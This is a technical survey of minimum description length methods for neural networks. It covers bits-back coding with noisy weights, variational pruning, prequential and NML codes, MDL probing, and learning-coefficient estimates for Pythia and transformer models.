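For a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the first term is ln 10 = 2.30 and the second is −0.37, so the weight needs 1.93 nats, or 2.8 bits. On a grid of width 0.001, the sender uses 7.96 nats on average and recovers 6.02. A grid a thousand times finer adds 6.91 nats to both, so the difference stays the same. A weight whose distribution equals the prior needs no bits, because the receiver could draw an equally good value without any message.

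Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace in 1990. Engineers have since built data compressors that use it. *Proteus* (2026), on compressing laser scans, points out that the sender needs a supply of bits for the first choice, an overhead that becomes negligible only over a long sequence. The freedom to choose can come from symmetry as well as noise. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) considers a network whose function stays the same when its weight matrix rotates, so the choice of rotation can carry the extra bits.

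### A trial with 105 molecules

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a task with little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. They used 105 molecules for training and 420 for testing. The network had four hidden units and 521 weights, about five for every training case. The prior was a mixture of five Gaussians that adapted to the weights during training.

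When they applied the full model term from the start, training quickly made all the weights equal, and the network predicted the average for every molecule. To avoid this, they multiplied the model term by 0.05 at first and raised the multiplier to 1 in steps. They ran the procedure five times and kept the network with the lowest total description length. The table gives squared error on the test molecules relative to guessing their mean.

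| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Noisy weights | 0.286 |
| L2 penalty, strength chosen on part of the training data | 0.317 |
| L2 penalty raised gradually, strength chosen on the test data | 0.291 |
| Linear regression with L2 penalty, strength chosen on the test data | 0.291 |
| Same network without a penalty | 0.967 |
| Linear regression without a penalty | 35.6 |

The noisy weights did slightly better than the L2 penalties without needing any data to choose a penalty strength. But the comparison used only one small data set, and a linear model came within 0.005 of the network, although the linear model's penalty was chosen using the test data.

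Hinton and van Camp found the lowest total description length in the useless network, which had all weights equal except the output bias and a relative error of about 1.0. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing weights. By a rough calculation, the useful network's reduction of the squared error on 105 targets to 0.286 of its original value saves 52.5 × ln(1/0.286), or 66 nats, which allows only 0.13 nats to describe each weight. A closer fit to the training data would allow somewhat more. Identical weights can add almost nothing to the description length, because an adaptive prior can settle on their common value. The network that predicted well was therefore a local minimum that the gradual schedule happened to reach. The trial supports using the divergence as a penalty better than it supports choosing the network with the shortest total description.

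### From noise to pruning

Hinton and van Camp could calculate the expected error only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) replaced the calculation with sampling. The method draws a set of weights from Q, computes the gradient as usual, and uses it to update both the means and the standard deviations. This works for most networks. Statisticians call the method variational inference because Q approximates the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data.

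Setting Graves's gradient for the variance to zero gives the noise level at which training settles:

1/s² = 1/σ² + F

Here F is the average curvature of the data term. If the data don't constrain a weight at all, F is zero and s equals the prior's width. s is close to 1/√F, the usual standard error, when the data constrain the weight tightly.

Graves trained a recurrent network with 139,536 weights to recognize phonemes in 3,696 recorded utterances. With learned noise, the error rate on the test set was 23.8 per cent. It was 27.1 without any penalty, 25.4 with the better of two L1 penalties of fixed width and 27.4 with a fixed L2 penalty. He then removed every weight whose mean μ was small relative to its noise s, using the threshold |μ|/s < λ. With λ = 0.5, 22 per cent of the weights remained and the error rose to 24.0, then fell to 23.3 after retraining. With λ = 2, 11.5 per cent remained,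 and retraining brought the error down only to 24.5.

The weights of the full network took an average of 0.53 bits each, or about 74,000 bits in total. After pruning at λ = 0.5, the remaining weights took 2.21 bits each, or about 69,000 bits in total, so the removed weights had evidently held almost no information. But as Graves acknowledges, a full description of the pruned network must also include which weights remain, and a code that treats all positions alike would need about 107,000 bits for that. Pruning made the network smaller and reduced the computation needed to run it, but probably made its full description longer.

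Removing whole units avoids most of this overhead. In *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) gave all the weights of a unit a common scale, with a prior concentrated near zero, and removed units whose scale was mostly noise. The noise in the remaining weights determined how many bits to keep for each. LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, shrank from 20, 50, 800 and 500 units or filters per layer to 5, 10, 76 and 16, while its error rose from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. An earlier method that pruned individual weights kept a similar share of them, 0.7 per cent compared with 0.6 per cent for the unit prior, but spread them over 14, 19, 242 and 131 units. The prior determines what kind of sparsity results, and on another small network the unit prior kept more weights than the earlier method, 10.6 per cent compared with 2.2.

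In the end, Louizos and colleagues stored a single set of weights in a conventional code. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018) point out in *Minimal Random Code Learning* that this does not achieve the bits-back code length. The receiver can recover the random bits only after receiving the training targets, and someone who wants only the network does not store those targets.

Havasi and colleagues' code comes close to that length without needing the targets. Sender and receiver use the same random number generator to draw a numbered list of candidate weights from the prior. The sender picks a candidate with probability proportional to Q/P and sends its number. If the list has e^D entries, where D is the divergence in nats, the number takes D nats. Because the list grows exponentially with D, they split LeNet-5 into blocks of 20 bits, each with about a million candidates, and retrained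 the remaining weights after coding each block. This compressed the network from 1,720 kilobytes to 1.52, with an error of 0.96 per cent, whereas Louizos and colleagues had needed 2.3 kilobytes. But the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, so hardly any are exactly zero, and the network is not sparse despite its short description.

Training with weight noise can also remove too much of a network. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), a network with 50 hidden units for predicting house prices ended with 39 of them switched off. The outgoing weights of those units were near zero with little uncertainty, which left their incoming weights free to stay at the prior, where they take no bits to describe. According to the paper, this is wrong in Bayesian terms because scarce data should leave the outgoing weights uncertain. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian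 Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) reports an extreme version in which, with enough hidden units, the network's predictions stay at the prior, although those of the exact posterior do not. Both papers give every weight independent noise, as Hinton and van Camp did, so the useless solution of 1993 probably wasn't just an accident of one small data set.

### Uses since 2025

The divergence is now a standard part of training Bayesian neural networks. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, presents the method as adding this term to the ordinary loss. The usual aim is to estimate the uncertainty of predictions, and description length plays little part. Some work still uses the divergence for compression or measurement. *SQS* (2025) prunes and rounds weights in a single training run, using a distribution with a spike at zero and a few clusters elsewhere. *Identifying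 Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) uses the code lengths of neural networks to judge which of two variables causes the other.

Several groups have applied it to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a one-variable function on every connection and add the results at each node. *Variational Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2025) comes closest to choosing a size by description length. It builds each function from simpler basis functions, places a Gaussian prior on their weights, and learns how many basis functions each layer should have. *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) instead treats the function on each connection as random to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions.

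*Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026) does the same for a model of turbulent flow, with Gaussian noise on some of the parameters. It gradually raises beta, the multiplier on the divergence, from zero during training, much as Hinton and van Camp raised theirs from 0.05. The sum is a description length only when beta equals 1. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* adds that variational objectives can be hard to optimize, which matters more for deep networks.

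### The precision of a constant in a formula

Noise is unnecessary when a model has only a few parameters, because one can calculate the best precision directly. Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data, is such a case. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, try every formula of up to ten symbols from a fixed list and score each by

−ln P(D | best fit) + k ln m + Σ ln c + Σ [ln |θ| + ½ ln F − ½ ln 3]

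The formula has k symbols of m different kinds, and c stands for any whole numbers that arise when simplifying it. The bracket covers one fitted constant θ. Its grid has width √(12/F), where F is now the Fisher information about θ in the whole data set. The code counts the grid steps from zero to θ and adds ln 2 for the sign. Rounding to this grid produces errors with variance 1/F, which equals the variance of the noise that variational training would reach under a very wide prior. In both methods, the code length per constant also grows as half the logarithm of the sample size, since F grows in proportion to the sample size. The score omits the half nat that rounding adds per constant, so it slightly favours formulas with more constants.

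Bartlett and colleagues applied this to 32 measurements of the expansion rate of the universe, H, at different redshifts z, which measure how much the expansion has stretched the light. They searched 5.2 million formulas. The table compares the top-ranked formula with the Friedmann equation of standard cosmology, in nats.

| Formula for H² | Data term | Symbols | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
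| θ(1 + z)² | 8.36 | 5.49 | 2.53 | 16.39 |
| θ₀ + θ₁(1 + z)³ | 7.28 | 12.48 | 3.76 | 23.51 |

The best value of θ is 3883.44, but 2.53 nats correspond to a grid spacing of about 620, so the code places the constant only six steps from zero. The Friedmann equation, in 39th place, fits 1.1 nats better but takes 8.2 more nats to state. This is not evidence against standard cosmology, because in simulated data that followed the Friedmann equation, the method needed about a thousand measurements of current quality to select it.

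AI Feynman, another symbolic regression program, uses the same precision for every constant. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) assigns a real number r a length of about log₂(|r|/ε) bits, with ε = 2^−30, or roughly a billionth. At that precision 3883.44 takes 42 bits, compared with 3.7 in the code of Bartlett and colleagues. They object that the fixed precision heavily penalizes real constants relative to integers and fractions. Such a penalty makes more sense when the data are nearly exact and the true formula contains constants such as 2 or 1/2. Udrescu and colleagues describe their lengths as a crude approximation chosen for convenience.

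### What the prior and the units change

The 1.93 nats in the earlier example depend on the prior's standard deviation, which was 1. The same noisy weight would take 4.11 nats with a standard deviation of 10, and 12.5 with 0.1. Units matter for the same reason. If an input changes from metres to millimetres, its weight must become a thousand times smaller to compute the same function, and under the original prior it then takes 8.7 nats instead of 1.9. Hinton and van Camp reduced the problem by rescaling all inputs and outputs to unit variance.

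AI Feynman's code has a similar weakness, because its length depends on the units of measurement. Measuring distances in kiloparsecs instead of megaparsecs would shorten the constant in the expansion formula from 42 bits to 22. The length of the Fisher-information code doesn't change with the units, because the constant and its grid width scale together. It does still depend on where the measurement scale puts zero. An offset of 20 degrees Celsius becomes 293 kelvins, which takes 2.7 more nats to encode at the same precision.

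The code for constants gives the j-th grid point a length of ln j, which corresponds to a probability of 1/j. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the lengths violate the Kraft inequality. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that a decodable message would be somewhat longer. One of the two priors that Louizos and colleagues use, proportional to 1/|w|, also integrates to infinity.

A formula's structure needs a prior too. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes a search for the energy function behind cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion just after the Big Bang. Counting symbols favoured exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which is unlikely to follow from any sensible physical theory. With one of the two lists of operators Desmond tried, a prior learned from published theories favoured θ₀(θ₁ + (ln φ)²) instead.

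Learning the prior from the weights can leave part of the message uncounted, although it seems to avoid an arbitrary choice. If each weight had its own prior, every prior could match its weight exactly, and all the divergences would be zero. The priors would then contain the information, and the receiver needs them too. Graves therefore warns that a prior should have few parameters. His had two for 139,536 weights, which is negligible. A learned prior still failed when he combined it with noise-free weights and an L2 penalty. The prior became extremely narrow, and the error rate was 35.1 per cent, compared with 27.4 per cent for a prior of fixed width.

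The mixture in the 1993 trial had 14 adjustable numbers, and Hinton and van Camp did not count the information needed to send them. If the 521 weights are treated as the sample, each number would take half the natural logarithm of 521, or about 44 nats for all 14. That is two thirds of the 66 nats that the useful network could save on its 105 targets if it fitted them as well as it fitted the test molecules.

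## Measuring a deep network without sending its weights

The codes for weights described so far become long for networks with millions of weights. But the sender can leave out the weights if the receiver trains the same network. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared this approach with codes that send the weights, using two sets of labelled images, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs). The receiver already has the images and needs only the labels. Each set has ten classes, so without a network a label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and all the labels take 199 kilobits (thousands of bits) for MNIST and 166 for CIFAR-10.

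### Three ways to send the labels

The naive two-part code sends every weight as a 32-bit number, then sends the labels using a code based on the network's predicted probabilities. The variational code instead uses Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights, and its model term is the divergence of the weight distribution from the prior.

The prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") sends the labels in order and encodes each one with a model trained on the labels before it:

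L = −Σ log₂ P(yₜ | xₜ, model trained on items 1 to t − 1)

The sender and receiver first agree on the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed. Retraining after every label would take too long, so Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels in blocks. For MNIST, the sender encodes the first 8 labels with a uniform code, at 3.32 bits each. Both sides train a network on those 8, and the sender uses it to encode the next 8. They then train on all 16 to encode the next 16, and so on. Once the receiver has all the labels, it can train the final network itself, so the sender never transmits any weights.

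The four-symbol sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 illustrates the sum. Suppose the model predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + ½) / (number of symbols so far + 1), as Grünwald and Roos suggest.

| Symbols already sent | Next symbol | Its probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 2.58 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/8 | 0.68 |

The total is 4.68 bits. Without the added halves, the 0 would have had probability zero after two 1s and an infinite code length. A fixed probability of 3/4, the best fit in hindsight, would take only 3.25 bits, but the receiver does not know it in advance. The difference of 1.43 bits is called the regret, and it takes the place of the model term. Four symbols are too few for learning to shorten the message, since sending them directly takes 4 bits.

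### From 4 kilobits to 428 megabits

The table shows the lengths that Blier and Ollivier report, in kilobits, with each network's accuracy on test images.

| Code | MNIST | Accuracy, per cent | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no network | 199 | 10 | 166 | 10 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4 | over 428,000 | 92.9 |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4 | over 14,000 | 93.3 |
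| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90 | over 92.8 | 70 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2 | 89.0 | 66.5 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5 | 45.3 | 93.3 |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5 | 34.6 | 93.3 |

The two-part figures come from other researchers' networks and are lower limits, because they count only the weights and leave out the data term. In the random-subspace version, training adjusts only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, which a shared random seed expands into a full set of weights. For the variational code, Blier and Ollivier elsewhere give 24.1 kilobits and 95.5 per cent accuracy on MNIST, and 61.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also picked the best network separately for each code, so the variational rows describe small networks and the prequential rows much deeper ones.

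Even so, the choice of network cannot explain gaps this large. Most of the bits in the naive code specify digits of the weights that hardly affect the predictions. The variational code avoids this waste, but it is longer than an exact Bayesian code by the divergence between the learned noise distribution and the true posterior. Blier and Ollivier suspect that independent Gaussian noise on each weight approximates the posterior badly, or that the optimization fell short. The exact Bayesian code may itself be long. They doubt that the prior is the cause, because several Gaussian priors gave similar results.

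The two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same total length when the conditions for the BIC penalty hold, but deep networks violate those conditions. The CIFAR-10 network in the naive row has about 13 million weights, so the BIC penalty would be about 104,000 kilobits, more than 2,000 times the length of the whole prequential message.

The prequential code also relies on more shared knowledge, because its description language includes the training procedure and any assumptions about images built into it. When Blier and Ollivier trained one architecture with and without batch normalization (which rescales activations during training) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the images), the architecture's code length changed considerably.

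Switching between models can shorten the code without changing the final network. A large network trained on a few hundred images may predict the next labels worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded new labels in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total code length became shorter only after 5,000. Letting the sender choose the best of several models for each block reduced the total from 45.3 to 34.6 kilobits. Switching between earlier and later stages of a single network's training did almost as well, at 34.9.

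Each complete message is a valid description of the labels, so its length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, and a shorter message gives a tighter limit. But a figure such as 45.3 kilobits depends on the labels, architecture, training procedure and code, so it is not a property of the network alone.

### The normalized maximum likelihood code

With the estimator used above, the regret depends on the sequence. It is 1.43 bits for 1101 but 1.87 for 1111. The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code makes the regret equal for all sequences. It takes the probability of each possible data set under that data set's own best-fitting parameter, then divides by the sum of these probabilities so that they add up to 1:

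L(D) = −log P(D | best fit to D) + log Σ P(D′ | best fit to D′)

The sum runs over every data set D′ that could have occurred. For four binary symbols, 0000 and 1111 each have a best-fit probability of 1. The eight sequences in which one symbol differs from the other three have 27/256 each, and the six with two of each symbol have 1/16 each. The sum is 3.22, so every sequence takes log₂ 3.22 = 1.69 bits more than it would under its best fit. No code has a smaller worst-case regret, because the Kraft inequality means that shortening one codeword requires lengthening another. This guarantee holds whether or not the data come from the model. According to *Theory as data compression* (2026), the NML code is central to the theory partly because its second term depends only on the model's set of distributions and needs no prior.

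For many models of real numbers, however, the second term is infinite. Suppose the model for a single measurement x is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. The best-fitting mean is x itself, so the best-fit density is 0.40 for every x, and its integral over the number line is infinite. If the integral includes only data sets whose average lies in a range of width R, it equals R√(n/(2π)) for n measurements. With R = 10 and n = 100, its logarithm is 3.69 nats, close to the 3.86 nats that a two-part code uses for the same mean. Doubling the range adds 0.69 nats, regardless of the data.

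Grünwald and Roos find such restrictions unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put the boundaries. They prefer to weight the parameter values with a "luckiness function" that keeps the integral finite, although someone still has to choose the function. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) points out that linear regression with more parameters than observations has the same problem. Such a model can match any targets exactly, and restricting its parameters merely makes the complexity equal the volume of the restricted space.

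The infinity does not arise for class labels, because a set of images can be labelled in only finitely many ways. But large networks can fit even random labels perfectly. If a network can fit every labelling of MNIST, each of the 10^60,000 labellings has a best-fit probability close to 1, so the second term alone is about 199 kilobits and the code is no shorter than the uniform code. The NML code allows for every setting of the weights, whereas the prequential code uses only the settings that training reaches.

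### A total without a list of parts

A short prequential code indicates that a network learns to predict the labels quickly, but not which parts of the network contribute to the predictions. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that the message encodes only labels, not weights. The code therefore doesn't assign each weight a length that could be compared with the error that removing the weight would cause. To find a connection's effect on the total code length, one would have to remove it, repeat the whole series of training runs and compare the totals.

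The order of the data can also affect the code length. It doesn't in the four-symbol example, where the predictions depend only on counts, so 0111 also takes 4.68 bits. But a neural network may learn more from some early examples than from others. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using the same order, or averaging over several, when comparing code lengths.

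### Probing what a network's activations reveal

Prequential codes are more useful for interpretation when researchers want to know how easily a property can be read from a network. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute for an input). Researchers usually report the probe's accuracy, but a flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the activations.

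Their control experiment used ELMo, an early language model, and about 950,000 words labelled with 45 parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's control task assigned each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same throughout, so the probe could learn the tags only by memorizing each word's tag. Each cell gives the real task first and the control second, with code lengths in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, per cent | Variational code | Prequential code |
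|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags took over 60 per cent more bits with both codes. Across ten probe sizes and depths, accuracy at this layer was higher on the random tags eight times, but their code was never shorter. Code length also separated layers 1 and 2 consistently, whereas their order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

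Only the variational code gave a smaller probe to inspect. Voita and Titov used the pruning method of Louizos and colleagues. In the probe of layer 1, it reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags. The two codes agreed much better here than in Blier and Ollivier's experiments, perhaps because Voita and Titov used a different variational method.

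A short code for a property does not show that the network learned it, let alone uses it. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones and probed for parts of speech in another collection of text. The prequential code took 462 kilobits from layer 0, 294 from the first random layer and 192 from the first trained layer. The untrained layers made the tags much easier to read by mixing in information about neighbouring words. The variational and prequential codes disagreed on one task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly shorter for the random second layer than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the prequential code was clearly shorter for the trained layer (55 against 65).

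### Prequential measurement in 2026

Recent work mostly uses the regret to estimate how much a network has learned. The regret is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, when loss is plotted against the number of examples seen. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) follows a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues in using this area to estimate how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. It describes the estimate as crude and not rigorous, but convenient when a loss curve is already available.

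*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* provides a partial justification by proving that, under a certain condition, the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights. The code for the weights is based on how often the same training procedure would produce them if the labels varied. Nobody can write this code down for a real network, and the condition fails when the network underfits or when its weights nearly identify the training labels. In tests with 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on new data and on training data. An estimate of the information in the weights correlated at only 0.25 with the gap in loss. Some of the regret's advantage is built in, because it adds up losses on labels the network has not yet been trained on and subtracts the final training loss, which makes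 it a generalization gap averaged over training.

Donoway and colleagues subtract the final network's loss on test data instead. The choice matters most for random labels. A network that memorizes 1,000 random labels from ten classes has a regret of about 3,320 bits relative to its training loss. If its predictions for new inputs remain uniform, the excess over its test loss is zero, because it has learned nothing that generalizes. The researchers want to tell whether fine-tuning, further training on a specific task, brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. An existing ability should need few examples, whereas a new one may need many before the model can generalize. Donoway and colleagues support this with theorems and toy models and leave the experiments to a companion paper. They also warn that learning the format of an answer can look like learning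 the task, so they recommend counting only the bits for the answer itself.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, come closer to explaining what a particular network does. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as small or large when the images also contained two other clues, a colour and a pattern of pixels at the edge. For each clue, they trained a network on data in which only that clue was informative and used its regret as the model term. The data term was the network's loss on the original task, multiplied by the number of examples. Colour, which is easy to learn but less reliable than shape, gave the shortest total with little data, and shape did with more. In a second set-up, the edge patterns were the most reliable clue but took many bits to learn, so they replaced shape only in large data sets.

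Marty and colleagues then shuffled one clue at a time to see which one ordinary networks relied on. The sample sizes at which the networks switched clues had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a jump. The method requires that the researcher can name the candidate clues and vary them separately, which is rarely possible with natural images.

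## Redundant parameters and codes for transformers

The BIC penalty adds half the logarithm of the sample size for every weight. If many settings of the weights give the same function, the penalty overstates the description length, because the receiver needs only the function.

### Two weights for one quantity

The smallest example is a network with one input x and two weights, a and b, in a row, so its output is y = abx. Suppose the data follow y = x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the true product ab is 1. Then a = 1 and b = 1 fit exactly as well as a = 2 and b = ½. The best settings form a curve, and the data contain no information about where on the curve the weights lie.

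With inputs of typical size 1, n observations determine the product to within about 1/√n. If each weight may lie anywhere between −2 and 2, the possible settings fill a square of area 16. The settings whose product is within 1/√n of 1 form two thin bands with a total area of about 5.55/√n. The sender only has to identify the bands, not a point inside them, and this takes the negative logarithm of their share of the square:

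ln(16√n / 5.55) = ½ ln n + 1.06

That is 3.36 nats for 100 observations and 5.66 for 10,000, an increase of 2.30. Encoding the two weights separately, each rounded to a precision of 1/√n, would take ln n nats plus a constant, which increases by 4.61 nats over the same range. The two weights represent only one quantity, so the code length grows as half of ln n.

Only a code that encodes the weights jointly achieves this saving. Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights do not achieve it, because the noise in a is independent of the noise in b. Near a = b = 1, noise in either weight shifts the product, so both weights need a precision of about 1/√n and their total code length again grows as ln n.

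The parameters' contribution to the code length also depends on the data. If the true product is 0, the best settings are all those with a = 0 or b = 0, which form a cross instead of a curve. The area around a cross is larger, and the same calculation gives 2.14 nats for 100 observations and 4.05 for 10,000.

Larger networks have many redundancies of this kind. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, as does any change to the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. Swapping two hidden units also preserves the function, but such swaps produce only a finite number of equivalent networks, so accounting for them saves a fixed number of bits that doesn't grow with n.

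### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models in which different parameters can give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted its main quantity to a single trained network. They consider the weights near a minimum of the expected loss and measure the volume V of the region in which the loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks,

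V ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. With k well-determined parameters, the region is an ellipsoid whose radii shrink as √ε, so its volume shrinks as ε^(k/2) and λ = k/2. In the example with a true product of 1, only the width of the bands shrinks, so λ = ½. For the cross, λ is also ½, but m is 2. Lau and colleagues give an example with an even flatter minimum, the loss w₁²w₂⁴, for which λ is ¼ although there are two weights. When m is 1, halving a small tolerance ε takes about λ more bits.

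Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned these volumes into a two-part code. Sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions that covers the whole family to within a tolerance proportional to 1/n. Each one gets a codeword whose length is the negative logarithm of the share of weight space that produces nearly the same distribution, so functions that many settings produce have short codewords. Compared with a code built on the true distribution, the whole message is longer by

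λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

plus a remainder that stays bounded in probability. This replaces (k/2) ln n and equals it when λ = k/2 and m = 1. The proof assumes independent observations and a true distribution inside the family. Urdshals and colleagues call the first assumption a severe weakness for language, although one can treat each chunk of training text as a single observation.

The coefficient λ, unlike k/2, can differ between two minima of the same network. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss that is 0.01 nats lower per observation. Ignoring the smaller terms, the second has the shorter total description length only above about 42,600 observations. A network of fixed size can therefore contain both a simple and a complicated model of the data, and either can have the shorter description, depending on the number of observations.

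Lau and colleagues tested an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated coefficient and raised test accuracy, even though most of the training losses fell to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise notes that the coefficient can distinguish models with similar training losses.

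### Compressing the Pythia models

If the coefficient measures how much information the weights hold, networks with a larger coefficient should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a set of open language models trained on the same text in the same order, with copies saved throughout training. They used copies of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000.

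Their main method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a few evenly spaced levels. They clipped the largest weights at whichever limit gave the lowest loss after rounding, and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They also tried several other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights.

| Change to the network | Relation to the estimated coefficient |
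|---|---|
| Rounding, with the best clipping limit | Levels needed rise linearly over much of training |
| Rounding, with the limit at the largest weight | Levels needed rise, but less linearly |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Share of parameters needed mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls |
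| Equal noise on all weights | No simple relation |
| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining | Curves too irregular to compare |

For the first method, straight lines explained at least 98 per cent of the variance within each model, after the researchers excluded some of the saved copies from the fits. Part of this agreement may arise because the estimated coefficient and the number of levels both grow during training, so they would correlate even if neither determined the other. The coefficient rises smoothly during training in all but the smallest models, and the number of levels looks much the same plotted against the training step as against the coefficient.

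The theory also predicts a size, but the data do not match it. The paper argues informally that each weight should need about (λ/k) log₂(1/ε) bits, which is λ/k when ε = 0.5. The estimated coefficients were in the hundreds, so for the model with 6.9 billion parameters the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, whereas rounding to even two levels takes one bit. The mismatch may partly be explained by the tolerance, since 0.5 is not small, and by rounding each weight separately, which cannot exploit redundancy between weights. The formula also makes the logarithm of the number of levels linear in λ, while the reported fits are for the number itself. The experiment therefore supports using the coefficient to rank copies of one model by compressibility, but not to calculate how many bits they need.

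### Estimating the coefficient

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that the only known way to compute the coefficient exactly is resolution of singularities, a procedure from algebraic geometry that is intractable in general. Exact values are known for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear function in between. The smallest such network is y = abx.

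For other networks, researchers sample weights near the trained ones and measure how much the loss rises:

estimate = nt × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

Here t, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. Each well-determined parameter adds about 1/(2nt) to the average loss and therefore ½ to the estimate. In the network y = abx, only errors in the product ab raise the loss, so the samples can move freely along the curve where ab is constant, and the estimate is correctly ½.

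The usual sampler takes small gradient steps and adds random noise to each. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the theorems guaranteeing its accuracy require that the gradient of the loss not grow too fast. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this condition when N is at least 2. They therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, where the true coefficients are known. A version that adapts its step size to each weight recovered the coefficients best, though no theorem explains why it works.

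Nobody has such a check for a language model. In theory t should be 1/ln n, but Urdshals and colleagues found this setting too unstable for Pythia and fixed nt at 30 instead. Because the choice affects the estimates, they compared only copies of the same model, measured with the same settings. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) examines this effect. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a data-centre processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the local volume directly, which takes far fewer samples and works away from a minimum of the loss.

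### Codes that approach the shortest program

The coefficient captures redundancy in the form of nearby weights that do the same job. A network can be regular in other ways, for example by repeating one block of weights in every layer, and a code will miss that regularity if it has no short way to express it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Peter Shaw and three colleagues at Google looked for a code for transformers that captures every regularity a computer program could express.

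Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if, for every data set, its shortest message is longer than that of any other two-part code by at most a constant, which may depend on the two codes but not on the data. A universal code must cover every computable model and describe each one about as briefly as the shortest program for it. A single transformer cannot do this, because its layers limit computing steps and its input length limits memory. They therefore consider a family of codes for increasingly large transformers. The family is asymptotically optimal if, at every size, the shortest message is at most a constant longer than the best one based on programs with matching limits on time and memory. As these limits grow, the message length approaches that of a universal code, up to a constant.

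They prove that such a family exists for transformer encoders, which read a whole sequence and classify it. The proof uses ALTA, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, to build a transformer that simulates a general-purpose computer. A program of z bits goes into extra tokens placed before the input, and the prior gives the resulting weights a length of z bits. The prior gives every other setting of the weights zero probability, so nobody could train with it.

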